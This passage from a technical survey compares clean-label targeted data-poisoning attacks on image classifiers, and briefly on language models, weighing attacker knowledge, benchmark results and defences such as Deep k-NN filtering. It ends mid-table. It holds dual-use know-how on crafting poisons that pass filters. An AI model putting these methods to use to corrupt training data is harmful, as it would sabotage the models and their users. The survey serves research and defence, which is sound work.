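It can hold even when a training step on the poisons moves the target's score the wrong way. For example, two poisons lie at $(4,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, both labelled $-1$, and the target is halfway between them at $(1,0)$. If the current weights are $(0.5,\,-6)$, the poisons score $-4$ and $5$, and the target scores $0.5$. The model already fits the first poison well, so nearly all of the training gradient comes from the second. A step of size $\alpha$ on both raises the target's score by about $1.9\alpha$, away from the adversarial label. But if the victim keeps training until both poisons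 have negative scores, the target's score must also be negative, because it is the average of theirs.

The example is contrived, but it qualifies a claim by Yang and colleagues that Bullseye Polytope implicitly aligns gradients. The target's features are exactly the mean of the poisons' features, as that attack requires, yet the cosine between the target's gradient and the summed poison gradient is $-0.89$. Averaging the features averages the last-layer gradients only if the model makes the same prediction error on every poison. A single poison in exact collision with the target both satisfies the polytope condition and matches the target's last-layer gradient.

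The polytope condition does not determine whether training will fit the poisons, which the gradient rules address. The condition also depends on fixed features. When the lower layers train, the poisons and the target move through feature space by different amounts, as they do after a feature collision, and the target can end up outside the poisons' convex hull.

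## What each method must know about the learner

To compute any of these scores, the attacker needs gradients or feature vectors from a network. The worked example used the victim's own model. In practice the attacker often has only an approximate copy, and the four rules differ in how closely that copy has to resemble the victim's model.

An attack can depend on seven kinds of knowledge. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers, and the weights are the parameter values learned in training. The training regime covers which layers train, where they start, how long they train and with what step size. Augmentation determines which shifted or mirrored versions of each image the victim trains on, and the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the batches. The attacker may also know the training data and the exact target image.

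Some of this knowledge makes the rest unnecessary. For example, an attacker who has the victim's pretrained feature extractor can compute feature vectors without knowing the training data or random seed used to produce it.

When a victim uses a pretrained extractor, "training data" can mean either the images that trained the extractor or those the victim uses to train the last layer. Koh and Liang's attack used the 1,800 dog and fish photographs that trained the last layer, but not the images that had trained InceptionV3. In the polytope attacks, the attacker trains surrogates on images like those that trained the victim's extractor, and does not need the clean images used to train the last layer.

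### The FAIL framework

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions whose initials give the framework its name:

- Features: the input features that the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows of the victim's learning algorithm, including its type, training procedure and parameters.
- Instances: the labelled training examples that the attacker has.
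- Leverage: the input features that the attacker can change.

A commercial malware detector may have a published architecture, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret features. Calling its attacker "white-box" or "black-box" would obscure which of these the attacker knows.

Readers can also use the framework to check whether researchers state the attacker's limits along each dimension and whether they test them. Suciu and colleagues judge that Muñoz-González and colleagues stated and tested the limits on algorithm and instances, but only stated those on features and leverage. Biggio and colleagues, in their attack on support vector machines, let the attacker read and change every feature without stating this as an assumption.

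In these attacks on image networks, two of the four dimensions are nearly constant, because the attacker can usually read every pixel and change any of them within the bound. Most of the differences between the four rules fall under "algorithm", which combines weights, architecture and training regime. The framework also has no dimension for the target, which Suciu and colleagues assume the attacker can read.

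"When Does Machine Learning FAIL?" used its own attack, StingRay, to measure how an attacker's limited knowledge affects poisoning. On images, StingRay is a form of feature matching. The attacker picks base images near the target in feature space and alters them to bring their activations in the third hidden layer closer to the target's. The victim was an already trained CIFAR-10 network, with all its layers trained further on batches containing poisons. Each setting had 100 targets.

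With full knowledge, the attack succeeded on 70% of targets. When the attacker did not know some of the pixels, the architecture or some of the training images, the rate was between 62% and 71%. Even an attacker who saw only the central 39% of each picture reached 63%. With 100 targets, each rate has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Suciu and colleagues attribute a drop from 69% to 62% to base images missing from the victim's training set, but that drop is only about one standard error of the difference.

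The attacker with full knowledge expected a 78% success rate, based on a local copy of the victim, but achieved 70%. The gap arose because the software did not process the examples in exactly the same order each time. This randomness lowered the success rate as much as withholding any of the knowledge that Suciu and colleagues withheld.

StingRay may work even when the attacker knows little about the learner because the victim trains on so much poison. Shafahi and colleagues, who include two of StingRay's designers, say that poisons must fill at least 12.5% of every batch, which they consider unrealistic. The attacker has much less room for error when the victim sees only a few poisons among 50,000 images.

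Limited knowledge reduced the success rate far more in a second test, on a linear classifier that labels Android apps as malicious or benign from about 545,000 yes-or-no features. Over 1,717 attacks, the success rate was 50% with full knowledge, 12% when the attacker knew 60% of the features and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. A model built on only some of the features approximated the victim poorly. Limited knowledge matters less with images, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the object is usually near the centre.

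The malware experiment also shows how separate gaps in knowledge combine. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data, the success rate fell from 50% to 27%. When the attacker had all the data but could change only about 40% of the features, it fell to 32%. With both restrictions it was 16%, close to the 17% expected if each restriction cut success by the same proportion as it did alone. The image experiments imposed one restriction at a time, so they could not show how restrictions combine, although a real attacker is likely to lack several kinds of knowledge at once.

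### What each calculation uses

The table below splits "algorithm" into its parts and adds the target. "Required" means the attacker computes with the victim's own version, and "surrogate" means the attacker uses something similar instead. "Not needed" means the attacker's calculation leaves the item out, though the result can still depend on it.

| Method | Weights | Architecture | Training regime | Training data | Augmentation | Random seed | Target image |
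|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, frozen features | required | required | required | required | required | not needed | required |
| Feature collision, frozen features | required | required | required | not needed | not needed | not needed | required |
| Polytope attacks | surrogate | surrogate | required | surrogate | not needed | not needed | required |
| MetaPoison, training from scratch | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate | required | not needed | not needed | required |
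| Gradient matching | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate | own poisons only | surrogate | not needed | required |

The influence attack requires the most knowledge of the learner because it uses the Hessian of the victim's training loss. The attacker must therefore know everything that shapes this loss, including augmentation and any penalty on large weights. The Hessian is an average over training images, so a similar sample might give a usable estimate, but Koh and Liang also retrained the last layer on the victim's data after every change to the poison. The attacker doesn't need the random seed, because a strictly convex loss has the same minimum whatever the starting weights.

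Feature collision requires none of this, but the attacker must know the exact feature extractor. The attacker must also know that the victim will keep the extractor fixed, so the table marks the training regime as required.

Polytope attacks do not require the victim's weights, but the attacker still has to know which layers will be trained, because this determines the layers at which the poisons must surround the target. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the victim overfits, and they call such a victim "rational". They chose training settings so that their victim networks would overfit the 500 fine-tuning images. A victim that stops training earlier might not fit the poisons, and then the guarantee for a target inside the poisons' convex hull would not apply.

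The polytope attacker needs data similar to the victim's, but the experiments tested only a narrow kind of similarity. Zhu and colleagues found that some attacks still worked when surrogates and victims shared no training images, but both sets came from CIFAR-10. This test does not cover an attacker who collects pictures independently, whose data would differ from the victim's in cameras, crops and labelling habits.

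MetaPoison takes the whole training set as input, since every simulated step mixes poisons with clean images. A similar set might work, because the surrogates are only stand-ins anyway, but in the main experiments of Huang and colleagues the attacker and the victim both used CIFAR-10's own training images. (In the fine-tuning experiment the attacker also had the victim's starting weights, so that entry would change to "required".)

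MetaPoison depends less on the victim's training regime. Huang and colleagues computed poisons on surrogate models with one set of training settings, then varied the victim's step size, batch size and regularisation. They trained 30 victim models for each of ten target bird images, with poisons making up 1% of the training data. Large changes in step size or batch size lowered the success rate somewhat, but the attack kept working.

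Gradient matching requires the least from the victim. The attacker needs only one trained network and the images to be altered, but that network also carries information about the rest of the data. For their ImageNet experiments, Geiping and colleagues downloaded models trained on the full ImageNet training set, so the attacker's network had learned from the clean originals of the victim's images. They reduced this overlap in tests with part of the data removed, but the attacker and victim still both drew their images from ImageNet.

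The augmentation entry also needs qualifying. Geiping and colleagues state that the attacker does not know the victim's augmentation, but their attacker prepares for random shifts, crops and mirroring, and the CIFAR-10 victims used random crops and mirroring. These are standard choices, so the guess is reasonable. However, the attack's high success rate when the guess is correct does not show how well it works if the victim uses something else, such as strong colour changes.

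Two recent studies add to the table but do not contradict it. The influence-guided attack of Rosser and colleagues worked best when the attacker had the checkpoint from which the victim resumed training, so access to the weights remained important even without frozen layers. Engstrom and colleagues succeeded against a standard network, which suggests that the attacker's training regime need not match the victim's, although their attack was indiscriminate and not clean-label.

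### White, grey and black boxes

Papers usually call an attacker white-box if it sees the victim's model, black-box if it does not, and grey-box if its knowledge is somewhere in between. These labels are hard to compare across papers because each paper defines them differently.

Zhu and colleagues classify both the influence attack and feature collision as white-box because the attacker knows the feature extractor. However, a defender who kept the last layer's training data secret would hinder the influence attack without affecting the computation of a feature collision.

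For victims that the attacker cannot inspect, Zhu and colleagues call the setting "grey-box" if the victim's architecture is among the surrogates and "black-box" if it is not. In their main experiments, the surrogates in both settings trained on the same images as the victim's feature extractor, so even the "black-box" attacker had inside knowledge. This is a large advantage, because both polytope attacks did much worse when Aghakhani and colleagues trained surrogates and victims on separate data.

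Geiping and colleagues call their standard setting grey-box because the attacker knows the architecture but not the starting weights, the batch order or the augmentation. Zhu and colleagues' grey-box setting is similar, except that Geiping's victim trains from scratch. The term therefore covers both a victim that can update only its last layer and one that trains every weight from a random start.

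In research on evasion attacks, a black-box attacker often sends inputs to the finished model and trains a copy on its outputs. None of these poisoners do this. A poisoner can't query the finished model in advance, because it doesn't exist until the victim has trained on the poisons. Even evasion researchers use "black-box" inconsistently. Suciu and colleagues contrast two black-box attackers from earlier work. The attacker in work by Papernot and colleagues knows all the features that the classifier uses, while the one in work by Xu and colleagues has only the raw data from which the victim extracts them.

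### Holding the target in advance

All four methods require a picture of the target, as the last column of the table shows, although the attacker can train a network to stand in for the victim's. The attacker needs the picture before the victim trains the model, which may be long before anyone presents the target to it.

How hard it is to know the target input in advance depends on the application. Suciu and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. If the app is already public, the attacker can download the same file that the detector will classify. In the spam example from Shafahi and colleagues, a retailer would have to know the text of a competitor's e-mail before the filter is trained. That is plausible if the e-mail is a newsletter that hardly changes, but not if it hasn't been written yet.

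Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a security system that classifies pictures of luggage to pass one particular suitcase as safe. The attacker has the suitcase but doesn't have the picture the system will take of it. Their main experiments don't cover this scenario, because they compute and test the attack on the same image file. Aghakhani and colleagues came closer by computing poisons from several photographs of a car and testing them on photographs from other angles, as did Chen, Zhao and colleagues in their 2024 work on physical objects. But the attacker then needs a varied set of pictures instead of one.

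The StingRay experiments with hidden pixels partly test this assumption. The attacker saw the target without its border, and the attack still worked about as often. But cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, whereas a new photograph changes nearly every pixel.

### Poisons for an unknown architecture

Researchers have tested ignorance of the learner's architecture more often than any other gap in the attacker's knowledge. Huang and colleagues used three networks (a six-layer convolutional network, VGG13 and ResNet20), computing MetaPoison's poisons on one and training the other two on them from scratch, with a poison budget of 1%.

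Poisons computed on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other architectures, including VGG13, but poisons computed on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet20. The similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain the success rate.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the cause is batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over the current batch. They think it may keep poisons from fitting one network too closely, and VGG13 lacks it. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because ResNet20 also has shortcut connections and more layers than VGG13. A more direct test would be to remove batch normalisation from ResNet20 or add it to VGG13.

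The result makes it less likely that a defender gains much by keeping the architecture secret. An attacker who does not know it can compute poisons on the network whose poisons transfer best, or on several networks at once, as the polytope attacks do. But the polytope attacks mostly failed on GoogLeNet when all its layers were trained, and gradient matching is also weaker on architectures unlike the attacker's unless the attacker uses a mixed ensemble.

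### Two attacks on a commercial service

In 2020, two groups tested their poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained image classifiers on labelled pictures uploaded by customers. Customers could choose a computing budget and a grade of model, but could not see the architecture or the training procedure.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisoned dog images that they had computed on ResNet20. They trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the models classified their target as a dog, and accuracy on other images hardly changed. That is at least four models, which could all come from two of the ten birds. If exactly four succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%, even treating the models as independent.

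Geiping and colleagues uploaded slightly under 950,000 ImageNet photographs, with poisons computed on a pretrained ResNet-18. Their only target was an otter, which they wanted the model to classify as a Labrador retriever. They trained five models on the same poisoned set. One model ranked "Labrador retriever" first, and all five ranked it among their top five predictions.

The poisons probably affected the top-five result, since the service had 1,000 classes to choose from. The size of the effect depends on where an unpoisoned model would rank the label for this picture, since an otter looks more like a dog than like most of the other classes. The attack success rate usually counts only the top prediction, which gives 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 72%.

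It would be tempting to set 20% on ImageNet against "above 15%" on CIFAR-10 and call gradient matching the stronger attack. But almost everything differed between the two tests:

| | MetaPoison | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Targets | 10 | 1 |
| Models trained | 20 | 5 |
| Poison budget | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perturbation bound | 8, plus a colour shift | 32 |
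| Computing time per model | 1 node-hour | 10 node-hours |

Some of these differences favour one method and some the other, and they can't be measured on a common scale. With a thousand classes, there are more wrong labels the target could receive, so a particular one is harder to reach. But a bound of 32 is four times the one Geiping and colleagues used in their main ImageNet experiments, and they say the attack on the service required the larger changes.

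The budgets are also misleading because each attack drew all its poisons from one class. Half a percent of CIFAR-10 is 250 images, or 5% of the dog images. A tenth of a percent of the ImageNet photographs that Geiping and colleagues uploaded is about 950. That is also the most they uploaded for any class, so nearly every Labrador retriever image in the training set must have been a poison.

In both tests, the attacker didn't know the architecture, the weights or the training procedure, which makes the tests more demanding than experiments that hide only one thing. But the attacker trained its own models on the same datasets that the service received, CIFAR-10 for the ResNet20 surrogates and ImageNet for the ResNet-18. An outsider attacking a company's private dataset would lack that advantage, and neither experiment measured how much of the success depended on it.

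## How the methods compare under the same conditions

The experiments that made each attack known differ in the same ways as the two tests on Google's service, so their success rates do not rank the attacks either. These are the conditions of one main CIFAR-10 experiment for each of four attacks:

| Attack | What the victim trains | Share poisoned | Pixel bound | Victim augments | Class pairs | Targets behind each rate (victims per target) |
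|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | all layers, from pretrained weights | 0.1% | none, plus a 30% overlay | no | fixed | 30 (1) |
| Convex polytope | last layer | 1% | 25.5 | no | fixed | 50 (1) |
| MetaPoison | all layers, from scratch | 1% | 8, plus a colour shift | no | fixed | 10 (6) |
| Gradient matching | all layers, from scratch | 1% | 16 | yes | random | 10 (8) |

A higher success rate may reflect a better attack or just an easier test. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how much success rates depend on the test conditions, then built a benchmark that uses the same conditions for every attack.

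### One change at a time

They started from their own versions of the original feature collision and polytope experiments, with random classes and 100 trials per setting. Feature collision faced a variant of AlexNet that trained all its layers, and the polytope attack faced a ResNet-18 that trained only its last layer. Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
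|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Class pair from the original paper | 80% | 83% |
| Victim pretrained with augmentation, using Adam | 42% | 37% |
| Victim pretrained with augmentation, using SGD | 51% | 12% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim, known to the attacker | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Feature extractor pretrained on other classes | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

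Augmentation during pretraining weakened both attacks considerably. It also raised the victims' test accuracy, from 74% to at least 82% for the AlexNet variant and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18. The attacks may therefore have looked strong partly because the original victims were poorly trained.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also write that training with SGD (gradient descent with one step size for all parameters) makes models significantly harder to poison than training with Adam does. Their results support this only for the polytope attack. Feature collision did slightly better against models trained with SGD, but the difference could be due to chance.

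Feature collision succeeded in only 4% of trials on ResNet-18, whether or not the attacker had made the poisons on that architecture. Its low success rate against an unknown architecture is therefore weak evidence about how well the poisons transfer.

The polytope attack did better when the feature extractor was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 other classes. This is probably because such an extractor was never trained to separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a ship's features are easier to move towards a frog's. Choosing class pairs at random made little difference by comparison, and the pairs used in the paper that introduced the attack were, if anything, slightly harder than random ones.

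A poison budget stated as a percentage proved to be a poor measure of difficulty. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the budget at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%, reversing their ranking. The ranking also reversed when both attacked the same frozen network, though success rates were lower.

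### Results on the shared benchmark

In the benchmark, every attack can change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale and faces the same randomly drawn targets and base images. The attacker has one trained network, and the victims train with data augmentation. In the frozen-feature tests on CIFAR-10, the feature extractor is pretrained on CIFAR-100, and the last layer is trained on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. Victims that train from scratch use all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. The TinyImageNet tests use up to 250 poisons.

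| Attack | CIFAR-10, known frozen extractor | CIFAR-10, other frozen extractors | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known frozen extractor | TinyImageNet, other frozen extractors | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
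| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest of the three feature-matching attacks when the attacker has the victim's extractor. (The paper's appendix gives 16% and 24% for the other two on CIFAR-10 instead of 22% and 33%, which doesn't change the order.) When the victim uses any other extractor, all three have low success rates, and even these overstate the effect of the poisons, because an unpoisoned model would sometimes give the target the adversarial label anyway. The victims with other extractors reached only 75% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If about 23% of a model's predictions are wrong and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it gives a random target the adversarial label about 2.5% of the time without any poisoning.

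The same calculation for a network with 94% accuracy gives 0.7%. Feature collision and the convex polytope attack therefore had about the same success rate against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch as would be expected without poisoning. Only gradient matching had a substantial success rate against these networks.

With training from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and gradient matching in 8 of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Bullseye Polytope failed on CIFAR-10, so its success on TinyImageNet needs explaining. One possible reason is that the attacker controls a larger share of the class on TinyImageNet, where 250 poisons are half of a class, than on CIFAR-10, where 500 are a tenth.

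A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports tests on TinyImageNet models trained from scratch, with a poison budget of 0.05% (50 images, or a tenth of a class). Depending on the group of targets, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 34% to 75% of trials, and gradient matching in 25% to 94%.

The victim network's accuracy may matter more. The benchmark's TinyImageNet network classifies only 59% of test images correctly, so many targets probably lie near a decision boundary. In the later paper's CIFAR-10 tests on VGG-13, Bullseye Polytope succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the targets that clean networks most often misclassified, and almost never on the others.

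The benchmark does not include MetaPoison or influence functions, and it tests gradient matching only on networks trained from scratch. No published comparison seems to cover all four rules under the same conditions.

### Gradient matching against the other objectives

Geiping and colleagues compared their own method with three others at a budget of 1%, against victims that trained from scratch with augmentation. The figures in brackets are standard errors:

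| Victim | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye Polytope | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network, bound 32 | 86.25% (9.4) | 35% (11.0) | 78.75% (7.7) | 52.5% (12.9) |
| ResNet-18, bound 16 | 90% (3.9) | 42.5% (8.3) | 3.75% (3.6) | 1.25% (1.2) |

Each rate comes from ten targets with eight victims each. On ResNet-18, gradient matching's lead is far larger than the errors. Feature collision changed the prediction in one of 80 victims, and Bullseye Polytope in three. On the smaller network, the 7.5-point gap between gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope is little evidence of a real difference. Feature matching can evidently work against a shallow network trained from scratch if the attacker may make large changes.

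Geiping and colleagues tested feature collision and Bullseye Polytope by putting each method's objective into their own search procedure. This isolates the effect of the objective, but the resulting attacks are not quite the published ones. For Bullseye Polytope, for instance, Aghakhani and colleagues matched features at several depths when the victim trained all its layers, and it is unclear whether Geiping and colleagues did too.

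Much of gradient matching's 47.5-point lead over MetaPoison may come from anticipating the victim's augmentation rather than from the matching rule itself. MetaPoison ran in its original form, which does not anticipate augmentation. Without anticipating augmentation, gradient matching had reached only 32.5% at the same budget and bound, no better than MetaPoison's 42.5%.

Geiping and colleagues also ran their attack on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 100 trials for each victim architecture:

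| Attacker's networks | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The attack that reached 90% on ResNet-18 in its original test reached half that here. The tighter bound of 8 is an obvious cause, although the targets and training details also differed.

Adding three more ResNet-18s did not improve the attack's success rate against VGG11, but using a mixed ensemble raised it from 8% to 35%. One poisoned dataset can therefore work against several architectures. The mixed ensemble included all three victims' architectures, so this result doesn't show whether mixing helps against an architecture the attacker has never used.

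Schwarzschild and colleagues report 25% instead of 36% for gradient matching on MobileNetV2, a gap of less than two standard errors. The two groups are not fully independent, because Tom Goldstein co-wrote both papers, as well as those that introduced feature collision, the convex polytope attack and MetaPoison. Bullseye Polytope is the only attack in these tables that another group developed.

### Which targets give way

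Ten targets is a small sample, given how much targets vary in difficulty. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* predicts a target's difficulty from a score, which is how often clean networks classify the image correctly during training. Gradient matching succeeded in 22% of trials on a photograph of a car that scored 99.9%, 90% on one that scored 68%, and 99% on one that scored 3%, which clean networks nearly always misclassified anyway.

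The same paper's frozen-feature experiments leave out such images and include only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training:

| Attack | Highest-scoring targets | Lowest-scoring targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

The score therefore predicts more than whether a clean model already makes mistakes. The table, which comes from a separate group's work, also confirms that Bullseye Polytope is the stronger attack on frozen features.

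A defender can compute a similar score without knowing the target's true label by measuring what share of clean networks predict the most common label. For the 20% of CIFAR-10 test images with the most agreement, the most common label was the true one 99.55% of the time. Over all test images it was the true one 80% of the time, so high agreement is more informative than low agreement.

A larger poisoning budget helps only modestly when the target is hard. In a test on ten hard and ten easy target images, grouped by score, gradient matching succeeded on the hard images in 64% of trials with a 1% budget and 73% with a 5% budget. On the easy images, it succeeded in 70% of trials with a budget of only 0.1%.

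The researchers also estimated the smallest budget that could make a clean network change its prediction. The idea is easiest to see in the last layer. Let $W$ be the last-layer weights of a network that gives the target the adversarial label, $G_c$ the average gradient of the clean images with respect to $W$, $G_p$ that of the poisons, and $b$ the number of poisons divided by the number of clean images. Training can come to rest at these weights only if the two groups balance:

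$$G_c + b\,G_p = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle W, G_c\rangle = -b\,\langle W, G_p\rangle$$

With $z$ for the class scores of a single poison, $p$ for its class probabilities and $y$ for its label, the poison's contribution to the right side is

$$-\langle W, \nabla_W \ell\rangle = z_y - \sum_j p_j z_j \;\le\; m, \qquad m\,e^m = \frac{C-1}{e}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. A poison whose label has a much higher score than the others has a tiny gradient, and one with nearly equal scores contributes little to the difference, so the contribution has a maximum. For ten classes $m$ is about 1.10, and the budget must be at least $\langle W, G_c\rangle / 1.10$.

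The researchers applied a bound of this kind to networks they had changed by one step along the negative adversarial gradient. The average estimates on CIFAR-10 were between 0.04% and 0.34%. In eight of the ten classes (all but dogs and horses), the adversarial label with the lowest success rate had a higher estimate than the label with the highest success rate. But the estimates varied widely between images, often by more than their average. They also don't guarantee that an attack will fail, because an attacker could reach other weights that misclassify the same target with fewer poisons.

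The paper recommends judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, which it calls the worst case. That is the right test if the attacker needs one particular image misclassified. If the attacker can choose among many images, the defender's worst case is the easiest target, where attacks succeed more often than their average success rates suggest.

### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

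Nearly all of these comparisons use convolutional networks and small images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are still common in 2026, and *SAGE*, for example, uses both.

The closest test on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, is *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024). It uses gradient matching for detection rather than attack, so that a dataset's owner can identify models that other people trained on it. The owner alters 0.1% of the ImageNet photographs within a bound of 16 and keeps their labels. A model trained on the altered dataset should then give secret labels to a set of secret images. Bouaziz and colleagues tested transformers and ResNets of several sizes and report that they could reliably identify models trained on the altered data. Confidence was lower when the owner's architecture or augmentation differed from the model's.

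This shows that gradient matching can influence a vision transformer trained from scratch, but reliable detection requires a much weaker effect than a reliable attack. A targeted attack needs the model to rank the label first, while detection can rely on top-ten rankings. With 1,000 classes, a model not trained on the poisoned data has a 1% chance of ranking a secret label among its top ten. The probability of this happening by chance for at least three of ten secret images is about one in 9,000.

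The secret images are also random noise, which is probably easier to push into a chosen class than a photograph is. Noise belongs to no class, whereas the hundreds of other otters in the training set help the model classify a photograph of an otter correctly. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which a clean-label attack makes a vision transformer misclassify an ordinary photograph.

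Most work on larger pretrained models has other aims. *CBV* (2026) studies clean-label poisoning of vision-language models, but its attack is a trigger backdoor. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* includes a small trial on a latent diffusion model, which generates images. The attacker disguises a copyrighted picture so that a model trained on the disguised version learns the original's style. The attack worked for one picture and failed for another with a simpler layout, so difficulty varies between targets here too, but success can't be measured by counting wrong labels.

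### Language models

The definition of a clean-label targeted attack is hard to apply to text. Fendley and colleagues point out that the division into targeted and untargeted attacks, which comes from classification, does not cover every case in which a model generates a sequence of text. "Clean-label" is also hard to apply to pretraining, where a model learns to predict each next token. The tokens in the text are the labels, so an attacker who edits the text also changes the labels.

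Most attacks on language models are also of a different kind. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a literature largely about triggers. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for instruction-following models, calls its attacks targeted, but its poisons openly contain the output the attacker wants, such as "Guatemala" or a particular year. These poisons are closer to label flipping than to any of the four rules.

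*Winter Soldier* (2025) is a more direct counterpart to gradient matching, adapting the method of *Data Taggants* to pretraining text. The attacker wants a secret prompt to produce a secret response, although the two never appear together in the training data. The attacker looks for a token sequence whose gradient resembles that of the secret pair. Since tokens are discrete, the attacker adjusts the probability of each token at each position and then samples text from those probabilities. The secret prompt again has no natural correct answer that other training data would reinforce. The objective does not require the sampled text to be readable.

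The main evidence on influence functions comes from Rosser and colleagues, whose edits to children's stories rarely changed a small language model's preferred word. In their cipher experiments, they altered the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, which an attacker who supplies only text cannot do. Even with that access, the attack on a 26-letter alphabet worked better for target shifts that share a factor with 26 than for other shifts. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method changes behaviour reliably only for images, and that its effects on transformers and language models fade with longer training.

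There seems to be no comparable test of feature matching or unrolled training on a language model. In such a test, small, label-preserving edits would make the model give a chosen wrong answer to one ordinary input.

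## Defences and what they reveal about each method

Most defences look for a trait that the poisons share, which depends on the method that produced them. Feature matching moves poisons towards the target's class in feature space, where a filter may find them. Gradient matching and MetaPoison do not require poisons to move in this way. A victim can also interfere with the pixels or the training, because all these attacks rely on small pixel changes that reach the training set intact and then push the parameters in a particular direction.

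### Neighbours with a different label

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, used the collision to find the poisons. The defender computes the feature vector of every training image and, before training, removes any image whose label is not the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space. A dog photograph that collides with a bird has mostly bird images as neighbours, so the defender removes it.

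The vote works only if $k$ is large enough. With $n$ poisons, at most $n-1$ of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons, so poisons cannot form a majority once $k$ exceeds $2n$. The defender doesn't know $n$, but Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in a class. With a much larger $k$, the neighbourhood includes images from other classes and the filter removes too many clean images. The target's class must also be large enough to win the vote. Protection weakened when that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, and duplicating its images restored the protection.

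The filter found 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images. It also found all 510 convex polytope poisons, but removed 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. In the collision test, however, the network that supplied the features had trained only on clean images. Peri and colleagues did not test poisons designed to evade the filter, and they describe it as a baseline that shows the need for more adaptive attacks.

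When *SAGE* retested Deep k-NN, the defence caught far fewer poisons. With 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 8, it removed an average of 34 feature-collision poisons and 65 Bullseye Polytope poisons. Peri and colleagues, by contrast, had blended the target into their collision poisons and counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. In the retest, feature collision succeeded in only 15% of undefended trials at this bound, so many of its poisons probably never reached the target's class. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in all of them, but it constrains only the mean of the poisons' feature vectors, so with hundreds of poisons, each can stay closer to its own class.

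Removing just a few of the Bullseye Polytope poisons cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% at a perturbation bound of 8. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' earlier finding that an attack on frozen features needs about 90% of its poisons.

### Why gradient matching passes the neighbour test

Gradient matching constrains only the sum of the poisons' gradients, so a single poison can contribute without having the target's features. Its neighbours in feature space may therefore be ordinary images with the same label.

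Geiping and colleagues tested this with a general outlier filter, not Deep k-NN. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) at a bound of 16. When the filter removed 500 images, 248 were poisons, compared with 200 expected from random removal. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisons, compared with 400. In the feature space of a victim trained on the poisoned data, the poisons were distributed much like clean images. That victim had already learned the poisons' labels, which probably makes the poisons harder to find than in a network trained only on clean data.

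Yang and colleagues tested Deep k-NN directly. It reduced gradient matching's success rate only from 25% to 21%.

### Statistics from every layer

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, looked for poisons in more than the last layer's features. Their filter uses a pretrained extractor with batch normalisation. At each normalisation layer $i$, it computes the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $v_i$ of every channel, the output of one filter across the image. It computes the same statistics for each class and measures the distance between image $x$ and class $c$ as

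$$d(x,c) = \sum_i a_i\Big[b\,\big(1-\cos(\mu_i(x),\mu_i(c))\big) + (1-b)\,\big(1-\cos(v_i(x),v_i(c))\big)\Big]$$

The constants $a_i$ weight the layers, and $b$ balances means against variances. If the nearest class differs from the image's label, the defender removes the image.

De Gaspari and colleagues tested victims that trained only the last layer, on 50 images per class. Poisons made up 14% of this set, with perturbation bounds from 10 to 30. The table gives average success rates over four architectures, counting only attacks that succeeded without a defence. Spectral signatures, the third method, removes images that stand out along the main direction of variation in the features.

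| Attack | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | Class statistics |
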